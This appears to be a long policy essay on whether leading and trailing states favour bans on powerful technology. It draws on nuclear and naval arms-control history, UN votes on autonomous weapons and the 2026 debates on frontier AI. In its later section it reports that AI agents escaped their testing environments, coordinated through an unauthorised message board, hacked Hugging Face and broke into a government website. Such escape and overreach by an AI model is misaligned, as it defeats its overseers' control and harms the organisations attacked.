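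The US and the Soviet Union each proposed an order of steps that suited its own position. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) puts the number of atomic bombs below 20 as late as 1947. Gromyko's convention would have cut that to zero within months, before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to begin by opening its territory to a survey of its resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the US would have given up little by then and could have walked away with what it had learned. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, objected at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to play both before the US decided whether to stay in the game.

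Baruch's plan also contained something close to a capability trigger. A plant that handled uranium would come under the Authority's management once it reached "the potential of dangerous use". The Authority would set this threshold and could change it as the science changed. The US would formally have given up control of the rule, but a body without a veto would probably have had a pro-American majority. Gromyko told the Security Council in 1948 that the plan would create an international trust under US control. A trailing state that expects to lose every vote has little reason to prefer an international trigger to one run by the leader.

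### What the two sides wanted

The proposals are poor evidence of what either government wanted. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers, concludes that he also wanted to deny the US any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense to attack Baruch's plan while offering a coherent alternative. In 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

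The Soviet position softened in one respect. In November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control. Within two days Stalin approved an extra point calling for special inspection bodies. The Soviet Union's place in the race had not changed, so the concession looks like a response to bad publicity.

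Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Truman administration had also lost hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda purposes. They warn that historians know much less about Soviet thinking than American thinking. Still, the episode shows that a trailing state gives up nothing by calling for a ban when it is sure the leader will refuse.

US officials disagreed about how long their country's nuclear lead would last. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran America's wartime science, thought in 1944 that it would last no more than three or four years, and they urged an international agreement. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Henry Stimson asked how long the US could safely enjoy its "momentary superiority". General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that Soviet industry was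 too backward and Soviet uranium too poor for a quick success. He opposed giving up the bomb unless war was abolished first.

These men all served the same leading state, and those who expected its lead to be short were more eager to bargain it away. That supports the prediction that preferences follow expected position. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, much closer to Bush and Conant's estimate than to Groves's.

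Apart from their concern about the lead, American officials relied on the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe as US troops came home. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that nobody else could arm. A government might object to an unverified ban for the same reason even if it were only level with its rival.

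The commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then left the vote without effect. The US had behaved as the common claim predicts, opposing an immediate ban and offering a staged limit that it could abandon. But the ten votes in favour included Brazil, Egypt and Mexico, which had no bomb and little prospect of one. Their ties to Washington explain their support for the leader's plan better than their place in the race does.

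### The naval ratios

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 froze fleets at different sizes. The US, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of each navy. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that all three stop building them for ten years, scrap those under construction and keep their total tonnage in a ratio of 10:10:6. The final text, published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the US and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also named every ship each country could keep.

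Britain had the strongest fleet going into the Washington Conference. The Japanese delegation put the ratio of existing British, American and Japanese naval strength at 147 to 100 to 70.5. According to the 1914-1918-online encyclopaedia entry *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), the British government gave up this advantage and accepted a freeze because it expected to finish third if the race went on. Britain could also keep competing in cruisers, which it needed to protect its sea lanes and which the treaty did not limit in number.

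American behaviour fits the claim less well. The US had the money to outbuild the others and would probably have taken the lead, yet it proposed the freeze. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes this largely to domestic politics. President Warren Harding faced a Senate campaign to cut naval spending and a public that wanted disarmament. He also saw that he could use the American advantage to threaten the others, and told Hughes that if they refused the freeze, the US would race them.

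Japan fared worst under the ratio. Its navy calculated that it needed 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, and the US navy's estimate was similar, so the Americans insisted on 60%. The chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted because Japan could not afford the race and needed good relations with the US. He also saw that the treaty would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. In return, he won a ban on new fortifications on most Pacific islands, which would make it harder for the US navy to fight near Japan. American code-breakers were reading Tokyo's cables and knew what Japan would settle for.

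Katō's decision fits the prediction that a trailing state will support a limit if it expects to fall further behind without one. But the treaty shifted the competition to cruisers. Warships of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns did not count as capital ships, and by 1925 the head of the US navy was asking for cruisers of exactly that size. Developers could respond to a threshold on AI training compute in the same way, by building the best model they can just below it.

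In 1930 the three powers extended the limits to smaller warships. The new limits allowed Japan almost 70% of American strength in these classes overall, but less in heavy cruisers. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, argued that refusing the deal would start a race Japan could not win. An assassin shot him later that year, and opponents of the treaties gradually took over the navy. Japan then demanded parity. Britain and the US refused, and Japan's delegates walked out of the London talks in January 1936.

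This reversal seems to owe more to changes in who controlled Japanese policy and what the ratio meant to them than to a change in Japan's prospects. British and American leaders were confident of winning a new race, and President Franklin Roosevelt had already persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships. One calculation did favour leaving, because under the 1930 deal Japan's heavy cruiser strength would peak at 72% of the American level in 1935 and then decline as the US finished its own ships. But fleet size had also become a measure of status, as the U.S. Naval Institute observes, and a trailing state may reject a freeze because it makes its inferiority official.

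### The test ban and the states that meant to catch up

In August 1963 the US, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they could still test underground. By then the two superpowers had carried out hundreds of tests, France fewer than ten and China none.

France and China both refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and France followed with a hydrogen bomb in 1968. Both kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. They expected to close the gap with the superpowers themselves, and the ban would have hindered them. Their refusal shows that trailing states do not favour every rule that slows the leaders and stops the gap from growing.

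The Chinese government called the test ban a fraud but, in the same statement, demanded the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, much as Gromyko had in 1946. The two positions are consistent for a state that is behind and intends to catch up, because a test ban would preserve the leaders' advantage and abolition would remove it.

A ban on superintelligence would leave today's AI models in use, so in this respect it resembles the 1963 test ban more than the convention Gromyko proposed in 1946. An AI equivalent of Gromyko's convention would force the leading companies to delete their best models. Soviet support for that convention is therefore weak evidence that China would support a ban on superintelligence now, and China's refusal to join the test ban is a reason to doubt that it would.

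These countries also provide some of the best evidence that preferences change with position. The Soviet Union demanded abolition when it had no bomb, and once it had a large arsenal it helped write rules that made it harder for other states to acquire nuclear weapons. France and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also covers underground tests, in September 1996, after each had finished its last series of tests earlier that year. Other things had changed too. The Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about fallout came before the 1963 treaty, and the end of the Cold War came before the 1996 one. But the timing suggests that completing the tests it wanted also made each state more willing to accept limits on testing.

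### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The US and the Soviet Union went further in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they drafted largely together. The treaty lets countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep their weapons. Only the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise, with no deadline, that the five will negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament.

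Few rules could suit a leader better than this treaty, so superpower support for it fits the common claim. It is less obvious why almost every other country joined. Stafford and Trager, who based their model of technology sharing on this bargain, point out that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. They attribute this partly to civilian assistance, which they think helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine, and partly to the protection of nuclear-armed allies. Many governments also had more to fear from a neighbour's bomb than from an American one, and the treaty promised to keep their neighbours from building one.

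The leaders' side of the bargain has proved less reliable. The superpowers cut their arsenals deeply after the 1980s, but none of the five has disarmed. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in exchange for security assurances from the US, Britain and Russia, but Russia invaded in 2014 and 2022. A country considering giving up frontier AI for a share of the benefits will want a stronger guarantee than the assurances Ukraine received.

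Most countries with serious nuclear ambitions initially stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. France and China did not join until 1992, when the treaty already recognised their arsenals. Argentina and Brazil joined later in the 1990s, after giving up any interest in a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

India objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was discriminatory, since it would permanently bar India from having nuclear weapons while letting its rival China keep them. Unlike China, India had signed the 1963 test ban, and its first prime minister had called for a halt to testing as early as 1954. So the government was willing to accept limits that applied equally to everyone and left India the option of building a bomb. In 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful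 purposes. India then refused to sign the comprehensive test ban in 1996, tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and declared a voluntary halt to testing immediately afterwards.

India may have refused to sign because it objected to unequal treatment, as an Indian diplomat would say, or because it wanted the bomb, as a sceptic would say. Either way, India was a trailing state that rejected a prohibition, and it objected most strongly to the one that let the leaders keep their nuclear weapons.

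### A ban without the leaders

Frustration with the unfulfilled promise of disarmament led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In October 2016 a UN committee voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to begin negotiations. The US, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against, China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favour. The countries with the two largest arsenals opposed the talks and the one with the smallest supported them, roughly as the claim predicts. However, none of the nine nuclear-armed states, including North Korea, took part in the negotiations.

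The states that took part in the negotiations adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with Singapore abstaining. The treaty bans developing, possessing and using nuclear weapons, and it came into force in January 2021. More than 70 countries have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons, so the treaty has not yet required any of them to dismantle one.

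The only vote against the 2017 nuclear ban treaty came from the Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend the negotiations. The US had urged its NATO allies in 2016 to oppose the talks, and most of them did. Japan, the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, also opposed them because it depends on American protection. Most of these countries had no nuclear weapons of their own but opposed the ban because of their alliances with the US. For the same reason, Europe and Japan might not support an AI ban that the US opposes.

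Nearly all the countries that voted for the treaty had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to build nuclear weapons. Voting for it required them to give up very little, so their votes are weak evidence of their preferences, even if they sincerely feared nuclear war. The same problem arises with UN votes on autonomous weapons.

### How far the analogy goes

The naval and nuclear treaties dealt with things people could count. A battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, and a nuclear test shakes the ground enough for instruments to detect. AI capability is much harder to measure, as the dispute over DeepSeek's test results showed. The closest equivalent to uranium is computing power, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or run an online shop.

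The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this mixture makes AI a "dead zone" for arms control. In their contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they say that inspectors could not tell civilian from military AI without seeing a country's commercial and military secrets. The Baruch Plan faced a milder form of this problem. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the US would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his state, and they doubt that better diplomacy could have solved the problem. For AI, the problem affects both bans and capability triggers, though a trigger also requires inspectors to judge how capable each system is.

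Governments owned the early nuclear programmes and could stop them by order, whereas private companies with investors, customers and lobbyists build frontier AI. A leading government may oppose a ban because its companies do. Much AI research is also public, and entering the field costs less than building a bomb did, so a lead may be shorter and the leader less confident of keeping it. Judging by the split between Bush and Groves, that doubt should make the leader more willing to negotiate.

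The largest difference between the atomic bomb and AI is who is in danger. An American bomb mainly threatened other countries, so the US could feel safer for having it. A superintelligence that escaped human control would also threaten its makers, which gives the leading state a reason for restraint that the US did not have in 1946. Leaders may not find that reason compelling, because the danger from AI remains largely theoretical. The 1946 talks failed even though Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do.

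Superintelligence also doesn't exist yet, and a ban may be easier before anyone has something to give up. The nearest nuclear precedent is discouraging. In 1944, a year before the first test, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating control of it. They refused. They were fighting a world war and worried about secrecy, so the episode doesn't prove much about peacetime, but they already wanted to keep the lead they expected to have.

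Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, additional ones are worth much less. That made it easier for the Soviet Union, and later France and China, to accept limits while they still had fewer weapons or less testing experience than the US. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. Stafford and Trager add that a partly developed bomb is nearly useless, whereas AI brings economic benefits at every stage of its development. A state that trails in AI may therefore never reach a level at which it is content to stop.

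## How states vote on autonomous weapons and military AI

Since 2023 the UN General Assembly has voted every year on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Nearly every state has recorded a choice, including the US, China and countries with no AI industry. No other votes on limiting an AI technology cover so many countries, so these votes help test whether states leading in AI resist limits and trailing states welcome them.

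These votes are a loose check on how a state's position in the AI race shapes its preferences, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict how armies use AI, not the training of new models. The leading state could comply fully and still extend its lead at the frontier, so it would lose less than under a ban on superintelligence. Autonomous weapons, like atomic bombs, also mostly threaten people other than their makers. The resolutions are also mild, since they are non-binding, contain no bans and mainly call on governments to keep working towards an agreement.

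### The votes from 2023 to 2026

States vote on each resolution twice. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, votes in the autumn. The General Assembly then votes in plenary session, usually in December, and only that second vote adopts the resolution.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Plenary (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
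| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

Support for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons has been high and roughly flat for four years, though the totals are easy to misread if committee and plenary votes are mixed or attendance is ignored. Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, noted that plenary support had risen from 152 to 166 in a year. But the 2023 plenary took place three days before Christmas, and 12 more states had voted yes in committee that year. Committee support fell slightly in 2024, according to the figures in CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* and Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. In autumn 2026 the committee passed that year's resolution by 163 votes to five, according to Legal AF's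 *U.N. Faces PRESSURE to REIGN IN AI Before It's TOO LATE* (2026).

The countries outside the majority are more informative. The next table shows plenary votes. A dash means that a state neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. Nearly all such states voted in favour, though a few were absent each year.

| State | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | – | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
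| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| India | Against | Abstained | – |
| Iran, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Poland | – | Abstained | Abstained |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Ukraine | – | Abstained | – |
| Britain, France, Germany | – | – | – |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa | – | – | – |

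Brazil and Mexico were among the 30 states that sponsored the 2025 text with Austria, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, was disappointed with the resolution, which dropped the international consultations that the 2024 version had ordered and only encouraged "further exchanges".

### Military AI and nuclear command

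A separate series of resolutions covers military AI in general, from logistics to targeting. Only Russia and North Korea voted against the first, in December 2024. The second passed on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the US, Israel and Burundi joined Russia and North Korea in voting against. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China, India and the main European states neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

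The 2025 resolution on military AI only arranged informal discussions in Geneva. Those discussions seem unlikely to threaten the US lead in AI, so its vote against the resolution probably had more to do with the government's view of UN rule-making than with the AI race. The US also voted that day against a text on preventing an arms race in outer space, which passed by 177 votes to two.

On the same day, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems. It demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are abolished. The resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, a much narrower margin than the other two.

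The nine states that voted against were the US, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The first six have nuclear weapons, but the other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against. Position in the AI race explains this pattern poorly, since the US voted with Russia and North Korea, which are far behind it. Possession of nuclear weapons explains it better, though not completely.

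The content of the demand cannot fully explain the objection either, because the US, Britain and France had pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the US and China had reached a similar understanding in 2024. The resolution does go further than launch decisions, since command and communications systems include the early-warning networks where armed forces may want AI to sift data. A government could also agree with the whole resolution and still not want the General Assembly to make demands about its arsenal. This suggests that a state may accept a limit on frontier AI in its own declaration or in a deal with one rival, but reject the same limit when a UN majority asks for it.

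### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully or keep under meaningful human control. Some states and the International Committee of the Red Cross would also prohibit weapons designed to target people. The second tier would allow other autonomous weapons under conditions, such as limits on the kinds of target and on the area and time of operation, and a requirement that a person can intervene.

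Most of the argument is about where to draw the line between the tiers. China told fellow governments in 2018 that it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which campaigners first took as a breakthrough. The offer did not extend to developing them. In a working paper of 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and listed five features of the unacceptable kind:

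- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns by itself and can grow beyond what its makers expected.

The ban is usually read as applying only to weapons that have all five features. Few commanders would want such a weapon, because it might attack their own troops. A swarm of drones that finds and attacks targets by itself would remain legal as long as an operator could call it back. China could therefore support this ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to build.

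The US has used a different method with much the same effect. In 2023 it joined Britain, Japan and other allies in proposing rules based on existing humanitarian law. The rules would forbid only weapons that can't comply with that law. Using such weapons is already illegal, so the prohibition would add little.

A narrow definition can let a capable state back a ban without giving anything up, so support for "a ban" is weak evidence of a state's preferences until the terms are known. The same could happen with frontier AI. If a treaty banned only AI that nobody can control, every developer would insist that its own model was controllable. The ban in the Statement on Superintelligence is harder to satisfy that way, because a developer's own claim would not be enough.

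A narrow definition doesn't explain China's whole record, however. China abstained on resolutions that merely encouraged talks, which it might have been expected to support if its preferred ban would not constrain it. It abstained possibly because talks could end in a wider definition than its own.

### The push for a treaty in 2026

The detailed work takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts, chaired by the Netherlands, had been drafting elements of an agreement since 2024.

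In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 the experts agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners thought drafting had removed a lot from the text, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged it a sufficient basis for a treaty.

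Ministers and UN officials met in New York on 23 September and called for treaty negotiations to begin in November. Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines sponsored the event alongside several organisations, including the Future of Life Institute. The Nigerian defence minister, Christopher Musa, argued that autonomous weapons were becoming easier to obtain and would affect far more than "a few technologically advanced states", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). This fear that the weapons will spread to neighbours or armed groups would give Nigeria a reason to want rules even if the gap between it and the US never changed. Musa also wanted states to be assured that restraint would not harm their security.

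The decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in the third week of November. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked it for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). More than 100 states wanted new law. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian*'s coverage, reports that seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led a push to finish a treaty within a year. A clear majority backed a slower plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

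*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the plan for a protocol was weakened. By Thursday evening every operative part was in dispute, and one sentence suggested that the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. During Friday night the majority gave up the word "protocol", then any promise that the result would be binding. Under the text at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia rejected that phrase and the word "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three.

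The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date. The instrument may have no legal force, and each party can still veto it.

Accounts differ on how far the US was responsible for this. AP attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition, while CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) names the US, Russia and Israel. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames the US and Russia equally in his headline, but the decisive refusals in his account of the last night are all Russian. The US helped weaken the text earlier in the week. It is unclear whether it would have accepted the two o'clock version, because under a consensus rule a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another blocks it. The Assembly votes are therefore better evidence of preferences, even though less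 depends on them.

### Does military capability predict opposition?

There is some connection between how states vote and how much they invest in military AI. After the 2023 vote, Human Rights Watch (2024) identified China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, which had all opposed or abstained, as heavy investors in military AI. Russia, which voted no every year, uses drones on a huge scale in Ukraine. By 2025 the US had joined the opponents, and most states with large autonomous weapons programmes were outside the majority.

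Russia's vote also shows that a state's rank depends on which race is being measured. Russia has no developer at the AI frontier, so as a trailing state it should favour a ban. But it is among the world's most experienced countries in drone warfare, and a treaty would constrain it in the middle of a war. Its vote fits the claim about leaders if the relevant lead is in the weapons under discussion, but it does not support the idea that countries far behind in frontier AI will want limits on AI generally.

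Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea fit the claim poorly. All have advanced arms industries and some are developing autonomous weapons, yet none has voted against the resolutions or abstained. Belarus, Burundi, Mali and Nicaragua have all voted against or abstained at least once, despite having little military AI to protect. Belarus depends on Russia, and Mali's military rulers had turned to Russia for help, so alliances more likely explain their votes. Argentina abstained on autonomous weapons in 2025 and, on the same day, was the only country to join the US and Israel in opposing a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East.

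Support from capable states is less surprising given that overall support shrinks as the commitment grows. In 2025, 164 states voted for a resolution that required nothing of them. In 2026, just over 100 wanted new law, more than 70 were ready to negotiate from the existing draft, and about a dozen backed a one-year deadline. None of the seven countries leading that last group is a major power in military AI. As with the nuclear ban treaty, the firmest support comes from states with little to give up.

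Several governments changed their vote while their place in the AI race stayed much the same. Human Rights Watch recorded abstentions by Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine in 2024, but none of them abstained in 2025. Fear of Russia probably contributed to the abstentions, since Ukraine was fighting it and the other four are on NATO's eastern flank, but that fear hadn't gone away a year later. India first opposed the resolution, then abstained, then did neither. It had argued that the subject belonged in the CCW, where it has a veto, and the 2025 text directed states back there. The change in the resolution explains India's shift better than any change in its prospects in the race.

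The American change matters most for the claim. The US voted for the 2023 resolution in committee and did not oppose the 2024 one, both under President Joe Biden. In 2025, under President Donald Trump, it voted against a version that asked for less on new talks, though the text did mention "future negotiations". American developers led in frontier AI throughout, so being ahead cannot explain the switch.

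Trump changed how the US voted on a request for talks, but the US, the leading state in AI, had been reluctant to accept binding limits under both him and Biden. Biden's government had also opposed a binding treaty and promoted a voluntary declaration on military AI instead.

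## What states said about frontier AI at the United Nations and in Paris

The votes on autonomous weapons bear only indirectly on frontier AI, but governments spoke about it directly at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. Of the 194 statements, 128 mentioned AI. Four years earlier only five delegations had raised it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The count measures attention rather than support for regulation, since it includes speeches against regulating AI as well as speeches for banning it.

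A recent accident had helped put the subject on the agenda. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models. The day before the debate opened, a scientific panel that the General Assembly had set up in 2025 published an account of the episode. Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that the panel saw a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm from AI. Governments drew very different conclusions from the same evidence.

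### Guterres and Trump

In his farewell address on 22 September, António Guterres urged leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI". Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. Urging leaders to help make a slowdown possible is a weaker request than urging them to slow down. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Guterres also wanted the countries leading in AI to provide information about emerging safety risks, and that he called for a multilateral framework to manage those risks.

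Two months later he was more specific. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify the risks, and safeguards to match, with independent oversight. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold the makers to account. Taken literally, the comparison implies more than he asked for, because regulators prohibit airliners and drugs from entering the market until their makers have shown that they are safe.

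Donald Trump spoke less than an hour after Guterres. He said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and announced that AI's official name was now "super intelligence". (He was renaming AI in general, so his praise for superintelligence shouldn't be read as a view on systems that far exceed human ability.)

In his speech, he expressed nearly every motive that could explain American opposition. He showed an industrial interest when he refused to stifle the growth of something he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. His use of the word "globalist" was a complaint about sovereignty. He also seems to think the risk is small, since he dismissed warnings that AI could kill everyone as coming from the same people who had warned about global warming. And he wanted the US to keep its lead, with the Justice Department watching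 over the technology. Any one of these views might have led a president to reject international control, so the speech isn't enough to tell how much the lead itself matters.

### The Call for Control, request by request

The day before Trump spoke, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an initiative led by Finland and Norway. It is the most useful of the autumn's joint texts for comparing bans with capability triggers. The signatories declare that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and make three requests.

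The signatories ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks. Only a government can make tests mandatory, so this request needs national laws behind it. The signatories also do not say what should happen to a model that fails. A duty to test before release would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they escaped during testing.

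**Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". Trusted evaluation matters to a country that would otherwise have to accept American or Chinese test results without being able to check them. Incident reports matter for a similar reason. On 23 September the Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese, one of the signatories, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June.

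UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Under the Call, this capability trigger would require states to consult when a system crossed the threshold, but it would not require anyone to stop building. NATO's founding treaty makes a similar distinction. Its members must consult if one of them feels threatened, but they must help only after an armed attack. States that met under the Call could agree on a halt, or they could just issue a statement.

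The Call also leaves out most of the details that would determine whom the trigger favours. The signatories don't specify which capability would activate it, who would test for that capability, or who would declare that a system had crossed the line. The Call proposes no halt, so the question of who could end one doesn't arise. Even the duty to meet depends on an institution that the signatories want states only to explore.

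A consultation would not change the capability gap by itself, so the leading state has little to fear from it in the race. A trailing state would gain a part in the discussion and some warning. That could matter a lot to a country with no frontier developer, which might otherwise learn of a dangerous system from the news. But consultation could also backfire if Emery-Xu and colleagues are right that close rivals drop their precautions when they discover how close they are.

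### Who signed it

The first list, dated 21 September 2026, has 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

| Region | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain; European Commission |
| Middle East | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
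| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Kazakhstan, Singapore |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| North America | Canada |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None |

The Call stayed open for other leaders to endorse, so later counts may be higher.

The US and China are missing, as are France, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. For some of the last five, absence plainly doesn't mean opposition. France and Britain made similar demands in the Security Council two days later. No Latin American leader was on the first list, although Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation of AI and the large technology companies in his own speech.

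Every state on the list trails the US, so the claim about leaders and laggards predicts that they will favour a ban. They instead asked for testing, incident reports, help with expertise and a meeting. Some may have wanted more and settled for what everyone would sign. But the group could have written something stronger, since neither the US nor China was in it.

Eleven of the 20 states belong to NATO. Their dependence on Washington didn't keep them from signing the Call, though in 2016 most of America's NATO allies followed the US in opposing talks on a nuclear weapons ban. They may have signed this time because the Call would require the US to give up so little. Trump's rejection also came a day later, when withdrawing would have been more embarrassing than not signing.

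The Call's signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The common claim is about a different gap, in the ability to build the most powerful systems. For Kenya or Moldova, which have no prospect of building a frontier model, access is the more practical concern.

The two aims of the Call can conflict. If a developer withholds a model it finds dangerous from general release, safety improves, but the best tools stay with the developer and its chosen partners. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports a small example that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, gave the Security Council. His company had used a Chinese model to help fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted. A country that relies on foreign models has reason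 to worry about safety rules that restrict access to them, and more reason to worry about a ban.

### The Security Council

France held the Security Council's presidency in September and called a meeting on AI for the 23rd. The Council had debated AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

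Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States and said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to put it under a new global governance structure. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) also quotes him offering allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits. He warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Kratsios thus ruled out a pause and any international body that might one day order one, while offering access on American terms.

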